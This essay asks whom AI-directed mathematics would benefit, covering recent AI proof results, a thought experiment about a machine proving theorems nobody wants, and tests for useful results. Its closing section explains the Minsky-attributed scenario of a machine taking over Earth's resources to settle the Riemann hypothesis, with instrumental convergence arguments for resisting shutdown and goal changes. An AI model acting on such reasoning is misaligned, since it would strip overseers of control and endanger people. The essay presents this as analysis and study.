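# Whose purposes would AI-directed mathematics serve?

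## What it means for an AI to direct mathematics

AI-directed mathematics is mathematics in which a machine rather than a person chooses which questions, definitions and conjectures to pursue. Mathematicians have used computers to do calculations for decades, and to find whole proofs since 2025, but in nearly every case a person still decided what was worth proving. A few programs already make part of that decision. The objection to letting them go further is that a machine pursuing research goals no person set would benefit no one in particular. The opposing view is that people could still use its results, learn from them, or pick out the good ones.

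### The parts of mathematical research

Proving theorems is the best-known part of mathematics, but somebody first has to choose a question, and often has to invent the definitions needed to ask it. A conjecture is a statement that looks true but lacks a proof. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody could have guessed it without first having the idea of a prime, a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Once there is a proof, somebody still has to check and explain it, which includes finding a shorter argument, teaching it and connecting it to other results.

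In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston described the usual picture of mathematics, in which mathematicians start from given axioms and given questions and look for a chain of deductions between them. He objected that this picture "doesn't explain the source of the questions". Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, divides the possible roles of AI into a proof machine, a conjecture machine and a theory machine, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 031*, an issue of the newsletter The Hallway Track. His division includes the early stage, where questions arise, that the usual picture omits.

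Software is most reliable at checking proofs. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the stated axioms and definitions, barring bugs in the checker. This can settle doubts about a proof. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack equal balls, relied so heavily on computation that referees could not fully certify it. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) recounts how a large collaboration called Flyspeck responded with a complete formal proof.

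Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what people meant. If a mistake in the definition made every odd number count as "prime", then every even number n above 2 would be the sum of two "primes", 1 and n − 1. Lean would accept the one-line proof, but it would not tell us anything about Goldbach's conjecture. Lean's acceptance also doesn't show that a theorem is worth knowing, or that any person can follow the argument.

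### Three degrees of direction

A machine working on somebody else's problem still makes many choices alone. On the way to a proof, it may introduce definitions and dozens of intermediate statements. Finding these is an instrumental goal, which a system pursues because it helps with something else, while a final goal is one it pursues for its own sake. The three degrees of direction differ in who sets the final goal.

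In the first degree, a person sets the problem. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a typical case. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov devised a method for finding the lowest point of a function, in which the size of each step depends on the path so far. Nobody could prove that the method always settles at the bottom rather than oscillating around it forever. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, put the problem to ChatGPT. The model kept returning wrong proofs that contained correct fragments. Ryu checked each proof, kept the correct parts and fed them back. Proving a simplified version took about 12 hours over three days, and the full proof took a few more days. Ryu had chosen the problem knowing who would care: "I know 10 people who would very much appreciate a solution."

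In the second degree, a person sets a measure and the machine uses it to pick problems. For example, a mathematician might write a rule that gives high scores to statements about whole numbers that are short, hold in the first million cases and do not follow easily from known results. A program generates statements, ranks them and tries to prove the highest-scoring ones. The mathematician has never seen these statements but chose the rule that selects them. This rule is an interestingness measure, and it is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the mathematician wants. The program can therefore score well with statements that are short, true and dull, such as curiosities about decimal digits.

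In the third degree, what the machine pursues no longer reflects anything a person chose. The example again has to be invented. In it, the same program repeatedly rewrites its own scoring rule until it ranks statements about objects no mathematician has defined by a standard no mathematician would recognise. A person started the program and pays for the electricity, but if that person had wanted something else from mathematics, the program's questions would not have changed to match. That is a fair rough test of whether a case belongs in this degree.

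Real cases can fall between the degrees. In October 2025 five mathematicians, working with Adam Wagner of Google DeepMind, used the company's system AlphaEvolve to look for large values of the d-invariant, which measures the complexity of certain networks of permutations (the ways of shuffling a deck of cards). AlphaEvolve writes short programs and evolves them towards a better score. It ran overnight and produced about 50 lines of code. One of the five, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed that the code shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of 2. When the group worked out what those lines did, they found higher-dimensional cubes inside the networks. Geordie Williamson, another of the five, estimated that this structure had been there to see for 50 years. People chose the objects and the score, so the system was far from setting its own agenda, but it led them to a structure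 they had not thought to look for.

### AI in mathematics in December 2026

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By February 2026, in a challenge called First Proof, models had solved more than half of ten research-level questions that mathematicians chose because they were unlikely to appear in training data. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, followed in November 2026 and was found with AI. Nearly all the celebrated AI results of 2026 belong to the first degree of direction, in which a person sets the problem. The large batch OpenAI released on 6 October does too. *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch from Quanta Magazine, noted that the company put forward proofs of two versions of the Kakeya conjecture, an established question about how much room a needle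 needs to point in every direction. There are exceptions among less celebrated work, and Quanta's April survey mentions algorithms that formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with minimal human intervention.

The use of AI in mathematics has spread quickly. Abrishami's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, with 6% crediting it with a substantial research contribution. In November, Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reported that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions. Some of the rise may come from authors disclosing their use more openly. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes opening every new submission in two fields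 for a week in September, partly to write to authors about their responsibility to report their methods.

In daily work, the person usually remains in charge. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Najib Idrissi (2026) describes asking models for references, counterexamples and proofs, giving any promising argument to two or three other models to check for flaws, and then reading it critically. Torres summarises guidance for doctoral students from a group of symplectic geometers. Its central principle is that researchers must keep authority over which questions matter.

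Knowing that a person sets the problem does not tell us which person. The Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians on AI, warns that mathematics may lose its autonomy in setting its research agenda when technical feasibility or commercial interests shape research directions, according to the summary by Universiteit Leiden (2026). A research agenda is a ranked list of the questions that receive effort and computing. If a company's marketing plan determines that list, people's purposes still direct the work, and the complaint is that they are the wrong people's. The objection to AI-directed mathematics is instead about research that nobody's purposes direct.

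### What people get from mathematics

Mathematics benefits people in at least three ways, and a machine's results might provide one without the others. The first is practical use. Nesterov's problem, for example, matters in machine learning because finding the lowest point of a function is central to training neural networks. An engineer who relies on a theorem needs it to be true but does not need to follow the proof, so a proof assistant's certificate may be enough.

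Human understanding is a separate benefit, and Thurston put it at the centre. His essay answered an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had cited his work on three-dimensional spaces as "a grand insight delivered with beautiful but insufficient hints". He was therefore partly defending himself, which *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out readers often forget. Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems, and he measured success by whether people come to think more clearly and effectively about it. He noted that people new to computers print out the first 10,000 primes and discover that they did not want the printout. He also thought the controversy over Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof that four colours suffice for any map, which relied on a massive computation, had little to do with doubt about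 the result and came from people wanting to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem was true.

Thurston's best evidence comes from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved a run of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and wrote them up in a style that few could penetrate. Within a couple of years mathematicians were leaving the field and advising others to stay out, although by his account many approachable questions remained. Later, working on three-dimensional spaces, he sent out notes in which he tried to convey how he really thought. The mailing list grew to about 1,200, and people around the world ran seminars on the notes. Even if one person could prove every theorem in a group's path, he wrote, "they are wasted if nobody else learns them". This account rests on one man's recollections, and he gave a second reason for the exodus from foliations,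 that newcomers also needed theorems to their own credit. But a fast machine prover might affect a subject in an uncomfortably similar way.

Jaffe and Quinn disagreed in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994). They wrote that understanding comes on many levels, that Thurston had described the level a teacher might want to instil in students, and that such a powerful mathematician should be careful about extrapolating to the needs of others. They have a point about reliability, since anyone who builds on a theorem needs it to be right, but this matters little if nobody reads the theorem.

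A machine could prove a theorem without helping mathematicians understand it. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* imagines a machine producing a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have known that the theorem was true but would still have had to discover everything that made the eventual proof important. Tarik Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI Crisis*, goes further, arguing that AI can assert new truths while adding almost nothing to collective understanding. That is too strong as a general claim. When Ravi Vakil of Stanford and two colleagues gave a system built on Google's Gemini a simple case of a problem in algebraic geometry, they could follow its proof line by line, and Vakil told Quanta Magazine that the proof's structure showed them how the general argument should go. However, they were experts working on a question of their own.

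The last benefit is the value people find in doing mathematics. Thurston wrote that people can feel real joy in rediscovering old results as well as in finding new ones. Aougab compares mathematics with dancing and music, which people do because they love doing them, and concludes that mathematics done entirely by machines is impossible by definition. That definition doesn't settle whether the machines' output, under another name, would do anybody any good. But the comparison does show that a machine cannot provide this benefit by doing mathematics for people, just as it cannot do their dancing for them. The August 2026 essay *mathematics is not rational really* similarly criticizes the technology industry's vision of mathematics without mathematicians, contrasting it with Aristotle's view that happiness is a kind of activity. For this benefit, it hardly matters who sets the machine's goals.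 People can enjoy their own questions while a machine works on questions it chose, unless the machine takes the money, jobs or time they need to do so. Aougab is most afraid of losing the time.

For a long time nobody had to separate these benefits carefully. The profession gave most authority to those who solved famous problems, assuming, as Aougab puts it, that success there went along with success at the other aims. The number of problems solved was then a tolerable proxy for understanding gained. With AI it may stop being one, as 25 Fields medallists also argued in September 2026. People can respond by choosing a different target. Students at the California Institute of Technology had planned a "Mathathon" in which teams would use AI on open conjectures. After thousands signed a letter of protest, the organisers changed the goal to finding new proofs of old results, including some that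 are very long and hard to understand.

### The objection and the counter-view

Set out as an argument, the objection runs:

1. Research benefits a person only if its results serve some purpose of theirs, whether that is use, understanding or the activity itself.
2. Results serve a person's purposes only if somebody's purposes guided the choice of questions.
3. When a machine pursues research goals no person set, nobody's purposes guide the choice of questions.
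4. Therefore such research benefits no one in particular.

On the counter-view, premise 2 is false because results can serve people who had no part in choosing the questions. People can use the results, learn from them or select the ones they want. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, states an aim that fits this view in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). The aim is to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries come from humans, AI or both together. Some would say instead that mathematical truth is valuable whether or not anybody benefits from it. That may be true, but it doesn't affect the conclusion, which is only about benefit to people.

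Taken strictly, premise 2 looks false, because one lucky find by an undirected machine would refute it. AlphaEvolve's cubes come close, although people had chosen the objects and the score. A more careful critic would therefore claim only that useful results will be rare when nobody's purposes guide the search, and that finding them among the rest will take too much work. Let p be the share of the machine's results that would be useful to someone, v the average value of a useful result, and c the effort of examining one result. Leaving aside the cost of running the machine, going through the results is worthwhile only if p × v is greater than c. If one result in ten thousand is useful and each takes an hour to judge, a useful result has to be worth more than ten thousand hours of work, or about five years of one person's full-time work.

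Software could do the sorting and bring c down. But a person would have to tell it what to look for, and would therefore still be setting a measure, only after the research rather than before it. The effort of understanding is harder to reduce, because understanding depends on digestion, the work by which mathematicians understand, simplify, teach and build on a result. Even answers to questions people asked can need a lot of digestion. In October 2026 mathematicians set up a public repository to annotate and revise OpenAI's write-ups, which, Torres reports, had incomplete citations and unclear proofs. If a machine had chosen its own questions and definitions, readers would first have to work out what question its result answered.

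## A thought experiment about an artificial mathematician with no human readers

In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a mathematician who specialises in commutative rings published a thought experiment about a machine that proves theorems nobody wants. This is an example of the third degree of direction, in which the machine's goals no longer reflect anything a person chose. The machine does nothing dangerous and its mathematics appears to be correct, so the story raises the question of who benefits without raising most other worries about AI.

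### The machine's treatise

The machine combines a language model for ideas, a theorem prover for rigour, and software for heavy calculation. Its builders connect it to the world's most powerful supercomputer, give it every digitised mathematical text back to Euclid, and ask it for truth and beauty. They hope for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, or perhaps a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. After months of computing, the machine posts a paper thousands of pages long. Experts struggle to follow the proofs, although the ideas look sound. Some of the calculations ran for so long that everyone accepts the results without checking them.

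The paper is also completely uninteresting. The machine has made up definitions, built more definitions on them, and proved layers of theorems about the results. The paper contains no objects that people care about and no problems they have been working on. Later that year, other machines release similar papers, each harder to follow than the last. They may be proving their own equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis every month, but no one can tell. Eventually they may replace the usual axioms of set theory with a formal language of their own, and then people could no longer even state their theorems.

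The story ends without anyone finding a use for the treatises. Its author then asks who all this work is for, and what people get out of their own pure mathematics.

In AI safety, alignment usually means getting a system to pursue what people want. The author uses the word more narrowly, calling an artificial mathematician aligned if the mathematics it treats as interesting is what human mathematicians would find important and interesting. The author defines mathematics as the study of statements in a formal system that are both true and interesting. The axioms settle only whether a statement is true, and infinitely many statements are. They don't distinguish the Riemann hypothesis from a random string of symbols that is also provable and much further from the axioms. A machine might spend months on such a string because its training happened to reward that, and leave no computing time for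 people's problems. The author thinks that aligning machines with people's ethical values is almost certainly much more important. But mathematics ought to be the simpler problem, and it isn't clear that anyone knows how to solve it.

The title of the thought experiment alludes to *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a possible future full of technological marvels but with no conscious beings to benefit from them. He compared it to a Disneyland without children. In the mathematical version, people still exist and can download every paper, but the papers contain nothing for them. They can also ignore the machine, retrain it or switch it off, which nobody in Bostrom's future could do.

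Baker's *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* says that AI has since helped to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. But people had posed that famous problem, whereas the builders in the story asked only for truth and beauty and left the machine to choose the questions.

### A new definition that leads nowhere

The story grew out of an experiment with ChatGPT. Its author asked for a new concept in ring theory, but the model kept returning standard ones and calling them original. When the author asked for a *fictional* concept instead, the model produced a definition the author had never seen.

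A ring is a system in which one can add, subtract and multiply. For example, Z/32 is the ring of remainders after division by 32, so 30 + 5 = 3 in Z/32. A unit is an element with a multiplicative inverse. In Z/32, 3 is a unit because 3 × 11 = 33, which leaves remainder 1, but 2 is not a unit because every multiple of 2 leaves an even remainder. The characteristic of a ring is the smallest number of 1s that add up to 0, which is 32 for Z/32.

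In effect, ChatGPT defined a finite ring in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter to be n-cohesive if pⁿ divides the number of its units for every prime p that divides its characteristic. The units of Z/32 are the 16 odd numbers from 1 to 31. The only prime that divides 32 is 2, and 16 = 2⁴, so Z/32 is 4-cohesive. Z/8 has four units, 1, 3, 5 and 7, and 4 = 2², so it is 2-cohesive. Z/6 has two units, 1 and 5. Since 3 divides 6 but does not divide 2, Z/6 is not even 1-cohesive.

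The 2022 model needed a lot of help with these examples. It first gave 32 as the number of units in Z/32, then listed the correct 16 but still claimed that 2⁵ divided their number. Models that prove research-level theorems no longer have this weakness, but better arithmetic does not make the definition more interesting.

The author thought that classifying the n-cohesive cases among the remainder rings would not be completely trivial, and that a strong classification in more general number systems might earn a place in a mid-tier journal. For the remainder rings, a standard formula does most of the work. Let a be the number of times p divides m, and let v(q − 1) be the number of times p divides q − 1. Then Z/m is n-cohesive exactly when every prime p dividing m satisfies

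(a − 1) + Σ v(q − 1) ≥ n,

where the sum runs over the other primes q that divide m. For example, 18 = 2 × 3 × 3, and Z/18 has six units. Both 2 and 3 divide 6, so Z/18 is 1-cohesive. When p is the largest prime factor of m, the sum is zero, because p cannot divide a smaller positive number. The largest prime factor must therefore divide m at least n + 1 times, and the smallest 5-cohesive example is Z/64.

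All of this is correct and may be new, although one reader of the thought experiment put the odds at about even that some algebraist had already had the idea. But it matters to nobody, because no one had a question about rings that this condition answers, and no other theorem is known to depend on it. Primes, by contrast, matter because every whole number above 1 factors into them in only one way, and proofs throughout mathematics rely on that fact. If somebody found a comparable fact about n-cohesive rings, the definition would become interesting.

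A theorem can also fail people in a different way, by being about something they care about in a form they cannot use. Akshay Venkatesh, a number theorist and Fields medallist, gives an example in an essay on how automation may change the language of mathematics, *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines* (2025). Groups are among the most important objects in algebra. They are systems with a multiplication and inverses, such as the symmetries of a shape. William McCune used OTTER, a theorem-proving program from Argonne National Laboratory, to prove that a single equation defines them:

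x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

Every group satisfies this equation, which is easy to check because nearly everything on the left cancels and leaves u. Proving the converse, that any system satisfying the equation is a group, is hard. The mechanical proof takes about thirty lines. Venkatesh prints the first three and asks whether readers can see how to get from each to the next. He says he could never use the definition in his course.

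The treatise in the story is both irrelevant and close to unreadable. The theory of n-cohesive rings has only the first fault, and McCune's proof has only the second. Better exposition would make the treatise readable, but people would still have no reason to study its subject.

Venkatesh also quotes Edward Huntington, an American mathematician of the early twentieth century. Huntington observed that the axioms permit only one answer once somebody has asked what a certain expression equals, but nothing in them requires anyone to ask. He located the origin of the question in "the realm of human volition". The thought experiment replaces human volition with whatever training has left in a machine, and gives that machine a very large computer.

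### Discarding what nobody wants

The main reply to the story is that a bad theorem does no harm. If people don't like a machine's results, they can throw them away and run the machine again, losing only some electricity. On this view, aligning an artificial mathematician is about as hard as getting an image generator to draw what its users want, which is a fairly easy engineering problem. Developers can reward the machine for results that people use and penalise it for irrelevant tangents. The machine may develop theory with no apparent use, as long as the theory eventually helps with something people want. The exception is a machine that does mathematics to make itself more powerful, because it would be acting in the world and its mistakes would be harder to undo.

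The comparison with images leaves out the work of judging a result. Anyone can reject a bad picture at a glance, but a team of experts might need months to find out that a treatise of several thousand pages contains nothing they want. Discarding results is therefore easy only if software can do most of the judging. The reply proposes a test that software could run, which checks whether access to the new theorem shortens the proofs of theorems that people care about.

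Suppose people want a proof of a target theorem T, and the machine offers a new theorem S. Let L(T) be the length of the shortest proof of T from results already known, and let L(T | S) be the length of the shortest proof that may also cite S without proving it. Then

score of S = L(T) − L(T | S).

If the proof of T takes 400 lines without S and 250 with it, S scores 150 for T. A theorem about n-cohesive rings would score 0 for every target anyone has thought of.

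S can never score more than the length of its own proof. Anyone who has a proof of S, and a proof of T that cites S, can join the two into a complete proof of T, so L(T) is at most L(S) + L(T | S). Proving S therefore gives a net saving only if S shortens the proofs of more than one target. If S takes 300 lines to prove and saves 150 lines in each of ten targets, the net saving is 1,200 lines. This fits the way mathematicians talk about their favourite theorems, which tend to recur as the key step in unrelated problems.

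Under this test, a person still supplies the purpose by choosing the targets, while the machine can invent any definitions along the way. That would move the artificial mathematician from the third degree of direction back to the second. Some programs already score how interesting their own conjectures are, although by different measures.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the proof-shortening test

The story's author accepted the test for short-range work. If someone is trying to finish a proof with tools already in the paper, it makes sense to reward a machine for getting closer to the end, and developers can train it on similar theorems whose proofs they know. The disagreement is about problems that need mathematics nobody has invented yet.

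The thought experiment uses Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Suppose that Fermat has just died, his contemporaries have found his note claiming a proof, and they somehow have modern AI but no modern algebra. Most of their machines try the methods of the day, such as factoring the equation, rewriting it and looking at remainders. One machine departs from these methods and starts writing about primary decomposition and Krull dimension. Another writes about "entwineable bundles". Which of these two machines should the trainers reward?

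Primary decomposition and Krull dimension are real mathematical concepts, while "entwineable bundles" is a made-up term with no meaning. An ideal is a special kind of subset of a ring, such as the multiples of 8 among the whole numbers. Primary decomposition extends the factoring of numbers into prime powers to ideals. Krull dimension measures the size of a ring by the longest chains of certain ideals inside it, much as a solid contains surfaces, which contain curves, which contain points. Both concepts became part of the foundations of modern algebraic geometry, which the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on. Emanuel Lasker proved the main theorem on primary decomposition for polynomials in 1905, and Andrew Wiles completed his proof of Fermat's theorem in 1994. For the nearly ninety years in between, anyone running the test with Fermat's theorem as the target would have given primary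 decomposition the same score as entwineable bundles.

The formula itself is sound. If the shortest proof of T runs through S, then citing S removes that stretch of the proof, and S scores about as high as it can. But nobody can calculate L(T) before T has been proved, and a program can only compare the proofs it finds. Suppose the full proof needs 1,000 steps, and the program can complete it by searching only when at most 50 steps are missing. Each of the first 900 steps then scores zero, because the program fails to prove T both before and after the step.

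The difficulty disappears in hindsight. Fermat's Last Theorem now has a formalisation in Lean, which Baker also mentions, and software can trace which definitions and lemmas a formal proof depends on. The software could credit each of them for its part, but Lasker's credit would come more than a century after his work.

The rejoinder's single target makes things look worse than they were, however. Early twentieth-century algebraists had other questions about polynomials and ideals, and primary decomposition helped with those almost at once. Emmy Noether gave a much simpler and more general treatment in 1921. A test with a long list of targets would have shown such progress within years. But the list would have had to include the questions Lasker and Noether cared about, and nobody in Fermat's time could have written those down. The list has to grow along with mathematics, so somebody has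 to decide what goes on it, and calculating the score doesn't help with that decision.

### Whether a machine could learn taste

The mathematicians whose work led to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could not have shown a sceptical trainer that they were making progress towards it. They relied on taste, a sense of which ideas were worth pursuing before anyone could prove it. Defenders of the discard-and-reward reply think that machines could acquire taste too, through selection. They suggest giving each of many copies of a language model different axioms and a distant target theorem, altering the copies slightly at random, and letting each search for a fixed time. Developers would keep the copies that reached their targets and repeat the process. Over many rounds, this would favour habits that prove useful much later, even though no intermediate step is rewarded.

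There was some evidence by 2022 that this can work. Luke Metz and colleagues at Google trained a small neural network, VeLO, to replace the hand-designed rules that adjust other networks during training. Training VeLO took about 4,000 chip-months, and the resulting optimiser worked on many different tasks without manual tuning. The developers had not specified which adjustments were good. But they could measure results on the training tasks fairly soon, and taste selected on quick results may not extend to slow ones. For results that take decades, the best available training data is history. One could give a model only the mathematics known in 1905 and reward it for picking out the ideas that later proofs used. However, there are few major successes to learn from, and the record is skewed because theories that led to nothing often went unpublished.

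Mathematicians discussed the same problem under Peter Woit's blog post *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* (2022). Peter Shor, who discovered the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers, noted that a theorem from one field sometimes turns out to be the tool that another field needs. His gut feeling was that this happens because the people in the first field had good taste. He called it almost the only sure sign that a research direction was worthwhile, and asked whether it would keep happening if computers were free to set new directions. Eric Lehman thought it might happen more often, because a model trained on far more mathematics than any person can read could learn what the widely useful ideas of the past had in common. Will Sawin expected developers to train provers mostly on artificial data, in which case a machine's taste would depend heavily on how they constructed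 that data.

Human taste isn't completely reliable either. Woit quotes a 1947 essay by John von Neumann, who warned that a mathematical field far from its empirical source may separate into "a multitude of insignificant branches". Von Neumann thought that neighbouring subjects still close to the source, or people with exceptionally good taste, could protect against this. The machines in the story have neither. They base each generation of definitions only on the previous one, which explains their drift better than any strangeness in how they work. Keeping some of a machine's targets in subjects that people already use might therefore reduce the drift.

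Letting experts judge which directions look promising creates another difficulty, which the story compares to deciding on research grants. Perhaps twenty people in the world can judge how relevant a very technical paper is, and most of them are friends of whoever wrote it. A persuasive enough mathematician could connect almost any topic to Fermat's Last Theorem. If a machine is rewarded for the experts' approval, it may likewise learn to make its directions sound promising whether or not they are.

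If these arguments are right, the extreme version of the story is avoidable. A machine that learns from human mathematics, and that developers keep rewarding for results people go on to use, is unlikely to fill thousands of pages without involving a single familiar object. Learned taste is much less help in distinguishing the next Krull dimension from the next entwineable bundle. Mathematicians cannot reliably do that either, so it would be unfair to fault only machines for it. But poor taste does more damage in a machine than in a person, who wastes only one career, because a machine can produce more pages in a year than a whole field can read.

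### Interesting results for the wrong reasons

James Weatherall and Jesse Wolfson, a philosopher and a mathematician at the University of California, Irvine, argue that something would still be missing even if a machine learned to predict what mathematicians find interesting. Their paper, *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026), gives a careful philosophical version of the worry in the story. They call a proof correct if someone could translate it into a formal system, and say it has epistemic value if it can do what mathematicians need proofs to do. They argue that a proof can have either property without the other.

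On their account, a correct proof lacks epistemic value if its conclusion isn't interesting, meaning that working mathematicians learn nothing from it that is relevant to their goals and values. The result may be trivial, or it may concern structures, such as n-cohesive rings, that are not well integrated with the rest of mathematics. They anticipate the old joke that there are no uninteresting numbers, since the smallest one would be interesting for that reason. One could make the same argument about proofs, but the goals that matter here are those of actual mathematicians, which do not include producing strings of permitted sentences.

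As an opposite case, Weatherall and Wolfson point to Henri Poincaré, who founded algebraic topology in 1895 with a paper full of errors. He wrongly claimed that any three-dimensional space passing a certain algebraic test must be a sphere. Correcting this led him to a counterexample and to what became the Poincaré conjecture, and work around that conjecture led to four Fields Medals, one of which was declined. His mistaken paper did far more for mathematics than a flawless treatise about nothing would have. Weatherall and Wolfson agree that a sound argument is necessary in the end, but they locate the value in the process of defining, guessing, checking and correcting, and treat the finished proof as one of its products.

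They are happy for computers to help prove theorems that mathematicians have stated and want, as long as people can understand the proofs. They are troubled by a system that also supplies the definitions and conjectures, choosing the ones it predicts mathematicians will like. They find two problems with it. Without human feedback, the system would extrapolate from what some fixed group found interesting, but mathematicians' interests keep changing in response to new results. Today's mathematicians do not share all the interests of mathematicians a century ago. They concede that continuing feedback could deal with this. People might even develop new interests in response to the machine's results, and the machine could then follow those interests.

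Even then, their other objection would remain, that the machine had produced its theorems for the wrong reasons. In human mathematics, new ideas come from a deeper understanding of old ones, among people who engage with each other's work. A machine's text is, they write, "essentially sterile". It could at best start a similar process in a reader's mind, and the contribution to mathematics would be what the reader then produced.

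The thought experiment is persuasive about what counts as doing mathematics, but it supports the objection to AI-directed mathematics less than it may seem to. An engineer who relies on a theorem gets the same benefit however it was discovered. A reader who comes to understand something new also gains, even if the reader deserves all the credit for the understanding. AlphaEvolve's five lines of code were sterile in this sense, but they led five mathematicians to cubes they had not thought to look for, and the mathematicians learned something. A referee raised a related difficulty, asking whether a well-written AI proof of a hard conjecture would be worth more than the work of a lone genius who never shares it. Weatherall and Wolfson agreed that it would. Their point was that even a perfectly sound AI proof has no value until people engage with it. That supports the objection's first premise,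 that research has to serve some purpose of a person's, but not its second, that somebody's purposes must have guided the choice of questions.

They also describe a more hopeful case, which they credit to a suggestion from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. A machine develops a body of new theorems, then writes textbooks, records lectures and answers questions to help people learn them. They accept that this could be helpful, as a good human teacher is, though the machines in the story never tried it.

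### Aleph(0) and its users

In an earlier essay, Venkatesh imagined a machine that has human users from the start. In the passage Woit quotes, the machine, called Aleph(0), teaches itself school and college mathematics and works through every exercise in a well-known series of graduate textbooks. The next morning, mathematicians download its "children" and run them on their own computers. Venkatesh asks what happens over the following decade. The name Aleph(0) plays on AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, and on the symbol for the smallest infinity.

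Mathematicians run the copies themselves and can direct them to their own questions, so there is little danger of a treatise that nobody asked for. It is uncertain, though, what mathematicians will want once they have such a tool. A talk abstract from the Fields Institute, *Tacit knowledge and partial automation in mathematics*, describes Venkatesh's essay as drawing attention to how mathematicians negotiate the value of results and reach consensus. The 2022 thought experiment assumes that human interests stay the same while the machines drift away from them, but with Aleph(0), human interests may change too.

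In his later essay Venkatesh suggests how that could happen. Mathematicians invent concepts partly to make long arguments manageable for human minds, and a machine has different limits. He compares his own solution of a competition problem with one by AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind. The problem was to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same for all large n. The only solution is a = b = 1. Venkatesh looked at remainders after division by a prime, as number theorists usually do, because arithmetic with those remainders behaves much like school algebra. He found that primes dividing ab + 1 could stop the greatest common divisor from staying the same. AlphaProof directly used remainders after division by ab + 1 itself, which amounts to treating all those primes at once. A trained number theorist can translate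 between the two arguments fairly easily. But if machines did most of the work, there would be less reason to develop the concept that suits people.

Venkatesh gives an example from his own work, in which he set up an elaborate conceptual framework just to determine whether a number was positive or negative. He likes the framework, but he and his coauthors would not have made the effort if a machine could have settled the sign. They would have got the answer they wanted, but other mathematicians would have missed out on ideas that nobody had known to ask for. The proof-shortening test would not measure this loss, because it scores only theorems that a person or machine has produced.

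Venkatesh thinks machines might change mathematical language so completely that today's mathematicians and those of the near future could hardly understand each other. Similar things have happened without machines. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a high school teacher, solved a famous problem of Gauss's with functions from an older, more explicit style of algebra. Mathematicians disregarded his proof until after his death. By the time they found that it was essentially valid, others had proved the result in different ways. Imprecisions in the older work he relied on and his position as an outsider both counted against him. Venkatesh suspects that the unfashionable style may also have mattered.

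## Minsky's machine for proving the Riemann hypothesis

The artificial mathematician's unwanted treatise does people little harm, since they can throw it away. An older story, usually credited to Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ends much worse. Somebody asks a machine to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about a function that describes the distribution of the primes. The machine calculates that it needs more computing power, so it takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. A person chose this question and mathematicians badly wanted the answer, but they don't benefit because the machine destroys them while working on it.

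The usual source for the idea is one sentence in the 2003 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which reports that Minsky once suggested it. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a page on a forum where people discuss AI risk, says only that it "possibly" comes from him. In LessWrong's version, the machine converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware. Bostrom uses the same version in *Superintelligence* and points out that this matter would include the bodies of the people who had cared about the answer.

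### How a harmless goal leads to a takeover

The machine in the story has nothing against people. The takeover follows from five assumptions:

1. The machine has one final goal, a correct answer about the Riemann hypothesis. Electricity, property and lives do not count for or against any plan.
2. It ranks plans by how likely they are to produce a correct answer.
3. More computing makes a correct answer more likely, so acquiring computers, energy and raw materials becomes an instrumental goal.
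4. Some chance of error always remains, so more computing always helps a little.
5. The machine is powerful enough to take what it needs, and nobody can stop it.

Other papers address the third assumption. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteract them. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gives the example of a robot that only plays chess. It needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it will develop subgoals of getting both.

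Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called a similar idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental goals, such as survival, improve an agent's chances of achieving many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even a machine that doesn't value its own existence has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't settle the Riemann hypothesis once it is off. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its final goal, since a machine with a new goal would abandon the hypothesis. Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns without any urge to do so, because not filing would interfere with other things they want.

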